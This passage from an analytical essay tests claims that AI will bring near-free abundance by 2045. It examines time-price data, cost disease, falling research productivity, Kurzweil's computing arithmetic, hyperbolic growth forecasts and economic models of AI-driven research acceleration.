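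The same reply objects to the wage used in the calculation, which is national income per head divided by average hours worked. Where the rich earn much of the income, that figure exceeds what most people earn, so goods look more affordable than they are. Horpedahl thinks the choice of wage matters little for American trends since 1973, because average, median and unskilled wages have moved together. Tupy and Pooley concede in Human Progress' *A New Way to Understand American Abundance* that their separate index for the United States uses averages and may not reflect individual experience.

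A bigger difficulty for a forecast about AI is that time prices only make sense for people who earn a wage. A time price can fall because the good became easier to make or because the buyer's work became more valuable, and the historical gains reached ordinary workers largely through their pay. If machines did most of the work, as Musk expects, a person without a job could face very low money prices and still have no wages to spend.

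Prices of any kind also leave out damage that the buyer doesn't pay for. In his reply to Tupy and Pooley in Cato Unbound, the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis accepts that Ehrlich was wrong about famines but argues that the problem now is harm to the climate and to wildlife. He also attributes the falling cost of resources to fossil fuels. If he is even partly right about fossil fuels, the price record reflects cheap energy as well as good ideas, and we can't separate the two using prices alone.

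### Aluminium, light and solar cells

The clearest cases of ideas making something cheap come from single products. Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but it binds so tightly to oxygen that for most of the nineteenth century chemists could extract only small amounts, at great expense. Builders capped the Washington Monument with a small aluminium pyramid in 1884, when the metal cost about as much as silver. Two years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing an electric current through the solution. The American price fell from nearly $5 a pound in 1888 to about 80 cents in 1893.

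Aluminium is the closest historical example of Singularity Utopia's claim that scarce intelligence causes scarcity. The ore had always been there, and people lacked only the method until Hall and Héroult supplied it. But the method uses roughly 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram, so aluminium did not become free, and power became the new bottleneck.

Light became cheaper for much longer. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated how efficiently lamps have turned fuel into light since Babylonian times, to price the light itself. Ordinary price indices track what people pay for candles, oil or electricity and largely miss the extra light that each new kind of lamp gives for the same fuel. He found that these indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

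In Tupy and Pooley's update of his figures, which The New York Times reported, an hour of light took 5.37 hours of work to buy in 1800 and takes about 0.16 seconds now. That is a fall of about 120,000-fold, or a halving roughly every 13 years. Part of the fall comes from higher wages rather than better lamps. Still, light is probably the best example of a good that has gone from a luxury to something most people in rich countries hardly think about, though they do have to pay for it. It helped that a household wants only so much light.

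The price of solar cells has fallen much faster than that. The 99.7 per cent drop since 1975 that Kurzweil cites means that a dollar now buys about 330 times as much generating capacity, a halving in price roughly every six years. Research caused only part of this drop. Prices have tended to fall by about a fifth each time the total number of panels ever made doubles, because manufacturers learn by producing and build bigger factories. At that rate, halving the price again would take about three more doublings, which would bring the total to eight times what it is now. A cleverer design might make that halving come sooner.

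These three products are famous because their prices collapsed, so they are poor evidence of how often that happens. The 50 commodities are a fairer sample, and their prices, measured in hours of work, have fallen about 3.4-fold on average since 1980. That may be the more useful number for *plenty in basic goods*. The gain for food is larger, though over a longer period. According to Tupy and Pooley's figures in The New York Times, an hour of American blue-collar work bought about 11 times as much food in 2019 as in 1919.

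### Housing, care and teaching

Horpedahl's main complaint about *Superabundance* is that it covers so little of what households spend most of their money on. Services make up about two thirds of American consumer spending, and housing makes up 35 to 40 per cent, depending on how it is counted. The book has about a page on housing. The only health care it covers is elective cosmetic procedures, whose price, measured in hours of work, has fallen since 1998. Tupy and Pooley argue that hospital bills would be lower too if hospitals had to compete as cosmetic surgeons do. Horpedahl replies that nobody can know this for sure, and that people shop for cosmetic procedures very differently from how they buy insulin or open-heart surgery.

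In the official American price index, the prices of hospital services and college tuition both roughly tripled between 2000 and 2022, while consumer prices in general rose by about three quarters. Hourly wages about doubled, so hospital care and tuition also took more hours of work to buy. The tuition figure needs some care, because many students receive grants and subsidies and pay less than the advertised price.

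A haircut shows why services behave like this. If a haircut takes half an hour and the customer earns as much as the barber, the customer must work about half an hour to pay for it, as was true in 1900. Lamps and steel mills could produce more per hour of labour, but in a haircut, a lesson or a night of nursing, the worker's time is the product, so its price rises with wages in the rest of the economy. Economists call this cost disease, after William Baumol's work in the 1960s.

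Someone who expects AI to make intelligence cheap can reply that it would also cure cost disease. No earlier invention could replace a teacher, so past prices can't show what would happen if one could. This reply is reasonable for tutoring and much office work, but weaker for nursing, where a machine would need hands as well as knowledge. It also means that forecasts for services have to rest on what AI can do, because the falling price of copper or light is no evidence for them.

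House prices have risen for a different reason. In most rich countries they have outpaced general inflation since the mid-twentieth century, mainly because land has become more expensive. Builders learned a good deal over the same period, but buyers spent part of their growing incomes bidding against each other for the same locations. Horpedahl notes that by many measures housing has become more affordable relative to wages in some American cities and states but not in others, and that the law restricts supply in many ways.

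### More researchers for the same progress

Price series record what ideas achieved but not what it cost to find them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that cost. They start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. To test whether it is constant, the economists divide a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it and see whether the ratio holds steady. They measure effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

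Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. From 1971 to 2014, the research effort of the main chip firms and equipment makers grew 18-fold. Since the growth rate did not increase, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

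Every version of the estimate shows a large fall in research productivity, but the figure of 18 depends on whose research counts. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues get a factor of 8 from their narrowest count of the industry's semiconductor research and 352 from Intel and AMD alone. The last number is so high because Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Missing records of early research would also exaggerate the decline, so the economists included firms that have since disappeared.

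They found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, so new industries have apparently not made up for falling research productivity in old ones. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) extends the finding beyond the United States.

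One objection is that the economists have chosen an odd standard. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Unsurprisingly, this takes more people. Measured by the density added, it is wrong to call the work "harder", because each researcher now achieves far more than before.

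The objection is fair about the language, but percentages are the right measure for anyone who wants prices to approach zero. The first halving of a $100 price saves the buyer $50. The seventh saves about 78 cents, and it takes more work to achieve if research productivity is falling. Inventors may still pursue it because cheap goods sell in large quantities, but the return on each further halving won't match the return on the first.

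The result also suggests that a one-time increase in research effort would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose that AI multiplied the research effort on chips by ten overnight and then held it there, and that ideas get harder to find as progress accumulates, at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured. Progress would start at ten times its old speed, then slow as researchers reached the harder ideas, returning to the old speed after 34 years' worth of progress. That progress would take about 13 years, which is still remarkable, but a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver it in 3.4. Sustaining a faster pace would require the number of machine researchers to keep growing, which might happen, since better chips make them cheaper to run.

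## How the year 2045 was calculated, and how such dates have fared

Computing has become cheaper much faster than aluminium, light or solar cells, and Ray Kurzweil used that trend to date the Singularity. By his count, a dollar in 2024 bought about 75 quadrillion times as many calculations per second as in 1939. In *The Singularity Is Near* he extended the trend to the point where machines would far exceed the computing power of all human brains, and arrived at 2045. Other forecasters have reached dates around the middle of this century by fitting an accelerating curve to the history of population or economic output.

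### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil treats thinking as a quantity of computing and measures it in calculations per second. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page from a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs his argument from the book. The core of it is short:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. Divided among ten billion people, that is 10¹⁶ each.
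2. By 2030 the world spends at least $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The machines built in one year then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. One year's new machines then add 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

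Kurzweil expected the events of the mid-2040s, but not those of the early 2030s, to expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as a singularity.

Every number in this calculation is either an amount of computing or the money spent on it. If all the figures turned out to be right, they would show when computing becomes abundant, but a separate argument would be needed to connect that to the price of anything else, such as food, houses or power stations. Kurzweil makes such an argument, running from energy to medicine, but he doesn't use it to calculate the year. Singularity Utopia also gives 2045 as its deadline for free goods, without any calculation.

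AI Impacts questions why the Singularity should wait for the billionfold mark. If factories produced the equivalent of all human brains every year from the early 2030s, that would presumably disrupt society a good deal, and Kurzweil gives no clear reason why it would not be enough. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound. In that case, something disruptive should have happened by 2045 at the latest, and it could happen at any time in the decade or so before.

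Another, minor gap is that Kurzweil counts the machines built in a year, while a comparison with living brains requires counting all the machines in use. AI Impacts thinks the two numbers are probably similar, because computers last only a few years.

The software matters more than the hardware. Kurzweil accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to learn the software of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. He pointed out that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that databases of scans were growing about as fast. AI Impacts objects that he never converted this into a number of years, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready when the hardware was. AI companies have since made most of their progress by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, with little help from brain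 scans. This helps his dates, because software did not have to wait for neuroscience, but it is not the reason he gave for expecting the software in time.

### Checking the date against chip prices

Kurzweil's 2024 essay for *The Economist*, which Bownds reposted, provides figures for checking the calculation almost halfway through the forecast period. Kurzweil wrote that the best hardware available in November 2023 performed 48 billion calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar, and that Nvidia's new B200 chip exceeded 500 billion. At the B200's rate, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

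The target of 10²⁶ is 2 × 10¹¹ times higher, which takes about 37.5 doublings. To reach it in the 252 months between 2024 and 2045, the computing power that a dollar buys would have to double every 6.7 months.

Computing power per dollar has never grown that fast for long. Kurzweil's 75-quadrillion-fold improvement amounts to 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months. He told the radio programme Science Friday that the record forms "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time, and at 18 months per doubling the target would be reached around 2081. Reaching it by 2045 requires the line to bend sharply upwards. The figures from 2005 already included this bend, since going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s takes 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one about every five months.

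Recent measurements show no sign of the bend yet. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divided the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, but even that was slower than one doubling every 6.7 months.

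The table applies Epoch AI's doubling time to Kurzweil's target and to three lower targets. It starts from his 2024 figure and keeps his assumption of a trillion dollars in yearly spending.

| Yearly new machines compared with all human brains | What $1,000 must buy (calculations per second) | Doublings needed from 2024 | Year reached at 1.7 years per doubling (range) | Doubling time needed to reach it by 2045 |
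|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ | 7.6 | 2037 (2035–2042) | 33 months |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ | 17.6 | 2054 (2049–2065) | 14 months |
| A million times | 10²³ | 27.6 | 2071 (2063–2087) | 9 months |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ | 37.5 | 2088 (2077–2110) | 6.7 months |

Kurzweil's early milestone holds up fairly well. Machines equal to all human brains would be produced every year from about 2037 rather than the early 2030s. The billionfold mark would come more than 40 years later than he predicted. Anyone who shares AI Impacts' doubts about the billionfold mark could therefore take the same trend as evidence for a date well before 2045.

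His assumption about spending also looks reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent nearly $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so a trillion dollars a year on all computing by 2030 is plausible. But more spending could not achieve the billionfold target. At the current trend, $1,000 would buy about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2045, too few by a factor of almost 40 million. Even spending the whole world's yearly output, which is about a hundred times Kurzweil's trillion, would not make up that shortfall.

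The starting figure of 500 billion is probably generous. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths, and a calculation with 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than one with 16-bit numbers but is less precise. Epoch AI adjusts for this by multiplying operations by their length in bits, and its average for late 2025 corresponds to about 350 billion 4-bit operations per second per dollar, or fewer than 90 billion 16-bit ones. Kurzweil's number for a 2024 chip therefore looks like a count of short, imprecise operations, and part of the tenfold jump from 48 billion may come from the change of unit. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, for mixing precisions in this way, which nearly doubles the rate of progress they find. Starting from the 16-bit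 figure would make every date in the table about four years later.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured Nvidia's chips over a longer period, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance on 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, but release prices doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found almost the same doubling time for chips used in machine learning, 2.07 years. None of these estimates is close to 6.7 months.

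The 2045 target might still be met if AI soon designed better chips and so tripled the speed of progress, but the calculation would then assume the intelligence explosion it is meant to date. Kurzweil mentions this feedback loop in his essay, but he credits it only with allowing computing to "maintain" its exponential path.

### Can better software count?

Whether better software matters depends on what the 10²⁶ stands for. If it is literally a count of calculations per second, software is irrelevant, because it can't make a chip perform more of them. But Kurzweil cares about calculations because they produce thought, and a program that reaches the same answer with half the calculations is as useful as a chip that is twice as fast.

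On this looser reading, progress looks fast enough. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running AI models on standard tests. For frontier models, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, which means it halved every three and a half to five months. If that continued, Kurzweil's 200-billion-fold gain would be complete between 2035 and 2040.

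There are good reasons not to extend that trend so far. The prices already reflect cheaper hardware, so they can't be added to the gains in the table, and they may also reflect lower profit margins. They show how quickly the things AI can already do become cheaper. A model that passes last year's exam for a tenth of the cost may still fail a harder one, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on difficult tests required more expensive models.

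Efficiency gains of this kind may also run out. Suppose that hardware continues on its current trend and software supplies the missing factor of 40 million by 2045. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so a computer would have to do the same thinking with about 260 million calculations per second. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but it would mean that evolution had produced a brain that uses at least 40 million times as many calculations as its thinking requires.

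Including software progress makes powerful AI before 2045 considerably more likely than it would seem from chip prices alone. It does not confirm Kurzweil's calculation, because his target was an amount of hardware and the rate of software progress is estimated from only a few years of data.

### Curves that reach infinity

Three forecasts other than Kurzweil's use *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate rises with size. Unlike his trend, which always stays finite, these curves reach infinity on a date the forecaster can calculate.

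A population that doubles every 50 years grows exponentially. After 500 years it has doubled ten times, and it is still finite at any later date. Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes 50 years, the next 25, and the next 12.5. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 years, so the population would be infinite after a century.

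The simplest equation that behaves like this says that growth is proportional to the square of the population. Its solution is

*N* = *C* / (*T* − *t*)

where *N* is the population in year *t*, *C* is a constant and *T* is the year in which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. A milder acceleration also suffices. As Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, explain, the curve ends at a finite date if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the population, however small. The choice of formula therefore guarantees that there will be a date, and all the data can do is say which one.

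Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made the best-known forecast of this type in the journal *Science* in 1960. They argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population deals better with nature and grows faster. They fitted the idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

In von Foerster's equation, the population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the day as Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

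The equation predicted world population surprisingly well for more than three decades. A list of later papers kept by Stuart Umpleby includes "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the population was still slightly above the curve, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

The formula fitted two thousand years of history and correctly predicted the next 34 years, but within another 26 it was wrong by a factor of more than three. It gave 6.8 billion people for 1999, when the world had 6 billion, and more than 28 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, as *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports, and the number of births has been falling since 2012.

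### The dates move with the formula

Johansen and Sornette tried again with population data up to 1998, using a slightly more flexible formula:

*N* = *A* + *B* (*T* − *t*)^*z*

The best fit put *T* at 2078. Similar fits to two American stock market indices gave 2067 and 2068. Johansen and Sornette considered such dates unreliable because the data are noisy, and added a term that makes the curve oscillate faster as *T* approaches. With this term, the fits to population and economic output both gave 2052, plus or minus ten years.

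The extra term may describe something real, but Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that adding terms almost always improves a fit. Formulas fitted to much the same population history have now given dates of 2026, 2052 and 2078. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust von Foerster's formula and notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

David Roodman's forecast is the most careful of the three and also the most relevant to scarcity, because it concerns the production of goods and services. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest figure is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. From the values he gives, the smooth curve through his data is roughly

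world product = $31 quadrillion / (2047 − *t*)^1.8

For 2019 this gives a little under $80 trillion, while the actual figure was $74 trillion. For 2037 it gives about $500 trillion, and in 2047 it reaches infinity.

Plagues, wars and inventions make history uneven, so Roodman built a version of the model with random shocks and ran it thousands of times. In runs starting from 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same median. The range covers the randomness of history and the uncertainty in fitting the model, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong form. That possibility is serious, because the model underestimated growth throughout the nineteenth century and has overestimated it since 1990.

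The closeness of 2045, 2047 and 2052 is weak evidence for any of them. Johansen and Sornette's date depends on the oscillations, Roodman's range runs from 2031 to 2063, and Kurzweil's year depends on a multiple of a billion, which he could have set higher or lower. When a hyperbola overestimates recent growth, as Roodman's does, refitting it with the new data will usually give a later date.

### Why the curves break

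Roodman explains the acceleration with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. People now have four times as much to invest, so each input rises from two units to six, and output rises from four to 36. Growth keeps accelerating because people invest output in better technology, which raises output again.

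The loop works only as long as every link holds. For most of history, more output meant more food, which meant more people and so more ideas. In the last century or so the link from output to people broke, because families in most of the world had fewer children as they became richer. Growth in world population peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Von Foerster's data ended ten years before the peak, so he could not have seen the slowdown in them.

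No real quantity could follow the curve to the end, either. The mathematics assumes that every invention spreads around the world immediately, but people take time to adopt them, and Roodman notes that any delay rules out infinity. Natural resources can also run down. When Roodman added them to a simulated economy, output exploded, used them up and collapsed. Johansen and Sornette accept that an infinite population is impossible and interpret the date as a sign of an abrupt change to a new pattern, which they thought might already have begun.

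Roodman thinks another economic explosion is still possible if the long-term pattern continues, most plausibly through AI. Machines could restore the broken link, since an economy can build more of them as it grows richer. A curve fitted to past output can't show whether they would, because that depends on AI and production.

### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Most readers can't check Kurzweil's assumptions about chips and brains, so his reputation as a forecaster is much of what persuades them. Peter Diamandis, who founded the training institute Singularity University with him, puts his accuracy at 86 per cent in a post advertising an event in May 2026, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. Kurzweil has rated himself even higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he graded 108 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*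 and found 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially so.

Other people have graded Kurzweil less generously. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, published on the forum LessWrong, volunteers assessed the book's forecasts for 2009, which were divided into 172 statements. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group judged only 30 per cent true or weakly true.

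The same book's forecasts for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers graded 105 statements. They rated 24 per cent true or weakly true and 67 per cent false or weakly false, with most of the latter plainly false. Several misses concerned virtual reality. For example, Kurzweil expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

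These percentages are rough. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers had to ignore how trivial a statement was, so safe and daring predictions counted equally. They also had to judge the world as it was in 2019, so a device released two years later counted as a miss. If one mistaken idea about virtual reality led to ten statements, it counted ten times. Still, the share of hits fell from 42 to 24 per cent as the horizon went from ten years to twenty, and Kurzweil published the 2045 date forty years ahead.

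Kurzweil's forecast for solar power is the one most relevant to scarcity. He used to predict, from another series of doublings, that it would meet all of the world's energy demand by around 2030. In his 2024 essay, he says that solar capacity has grown about 2-million-fold since 1975, doubling every 2.3 years, so he was right to expect very fast growth. But he also concedes that solar power doesn't yet dominate. An energy source that supplies 3 per cent of demand needs only five more doublings to reach 96 per cent, but those five, unlike the early ones, would have to replace most of the world's power stations, vehicles and boilers, and meet demand in winter.

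His forecast for AGI has aged much better. In 1999 he predicted it for 2029, and he says most experts then thought he had switched to writing fiction. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports that he stood by that year on Diamandis's podcast and expected that people "really won't be convinced in 2026". Many experts now expect AGI even sooner, so he jokes that he has gone from optimist to pessimist without changing his prediction. He has, however, adopted a harder standard for AGI, which would make the forecast more impressive if it came true. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for a judge to mistake it for a person, and treated this as proof of human-level intelligence. According to a summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he now says that the test only requires matching an ordinary person,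 while AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields.

Kurzweil's target for 2045 has become easier. In an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that human intelligence "will expand a millionfold" by then, once people have merged with AI, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). The Lifeboat Foundation's summary gives a thousandfold increase by the same year. Both figures describe people who have merged with machines, while the billion in the 2005 calculation compared a year's new computers with all human brains, so the old and new figures may not measure quite the same thing. Even so, if the year came from the trend in computing, a target of a million instead of a billion should be reached about 17 years earlier at the current pace, yet Kurzweil still gives 2045.

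## Models and measurements of AI that improves AI

Economists and AI researchers have begun to study what happens to research when machines do it, starting with research on improving AI. I. J. Good was sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. Researchers now treat this as an open question, and they try to answer it by estimating a number that shows whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the difficulty of finding the next one.

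### The software loop

AI improves through better chips and better software, including code, training methods and data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because it is quicker to change. New chips can take years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once. Three of the paper's 22 authors work for OpenAI or Anthropic.

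Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements to the software. This workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than today's systems.

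A large workforce does not guarantee an explosion, because ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues measured for chips and crops. Chan and colleagues set the two effects against each other with a standard formula from growth economics:

improvement per year = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the research labour used to improve it. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

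The *returns to research effort*, written *r*, is the ratio λ/β. If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, which is more than enough to double the research effort again. The table shows what happens at three values of *r* if β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
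| Fifth doubling | 27.6 months | 12 months | 4.0 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 1.0 month |
| Time for all ten (a thousandfold improvement) | 30 years | 10 years | 3.9 years |

If *r* is 0.7, software keeps improving but at a slowing rate, even with AI doing all the research. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. If *r* is 1.4, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into the three months after the tenth. Von Foerster's doomsday prediction came from the same mathematics. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

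### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The average values of λ and β are 1.40 and 1.01, almost the same as in the last column of the table. At present, better software alone halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every four and a half months. Starting from that pace, each further halving would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

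The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research. If this calculation is right, full automation before mid-2043 would bring the tenfold pace by 2045.

The calculation's reliability depends on the estimate of *r*, which has wide ranges of uncertainty. The 90 per cent range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists a published estimate for computer chess, with a central value of 0.83. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so they could miss contributions from neighbouring fields.

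A more serious problem is that computing power grew enormously over the same period. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. A statistical estimate may attribute such gains to better software even though they also needed more chips. If so, *r* would be lower than the historical estimates if the supply of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why *r* might be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and a more capable AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

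The value of 1.40 for λ also looks odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas other models of AI research cap λ at 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. But if λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold pace arrives only about six months later, after about 23 months instead of 17. An *r* below 1 would matter far more, because the tenfold pace would never arrive.

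### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues discuss three other frictions: a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. The dispute about computing power is the most developed, and one study of it reached two opposite answers.

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training trial models, which takes chips. In a software explosion, the number of researchers would multiply while the number of chips stayed roughly the same. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far the extra researchers could make up for the shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better.

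Whether AI that improves AI could cause an intelligence explosion depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research labour and computing power count equally at the start, and that labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2.58, total research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, however much more labour is added. If σ is 0, it does not rise. When σ is below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But then human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

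To estimate σ, they looked at how AI companies' purchases changed with prices. Their data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. In one version, researchers need computing power, whatever the size of their experiments. In the other, researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so each experiment takes more computing power as the models grow.

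| | Computing power as such | Experiments near full size |
|---|---|---|
| Price compared with wages | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 (in effect 0) |
| What it implies | Researchers can stand in for chips, so an explosion is plausible | A shortage of chips would almost certainly prevent an explosion |

Both estimates reflect a shift in the companies' research budgets from wages toward computing. The price of a calculation fell, and buyers who spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace other things. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it.

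Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but some ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one. To remove the bottleneck, the ability to learn from small experiments would have to keep improving, and AI researchers may or may not be able to achieve that.

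The data can't distinguish between them either. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training, a fraction they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which makes it hard to learn how much they matter. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs took 10 per cent. An error in the fraction would do no harm if it were the same every year, but if the true fraction changed a lot, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

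*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and proposes better tests. A company could give its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though it might cost less with AI workers in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would speed up progress nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the loop of AI improving AI.

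### More workers or better ones

The formula behind *r* treats the quality and the number of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, this means enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

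An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do slow down everything else, as in Baumol's cost disease. If only capability improves, a company has to spread a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks.

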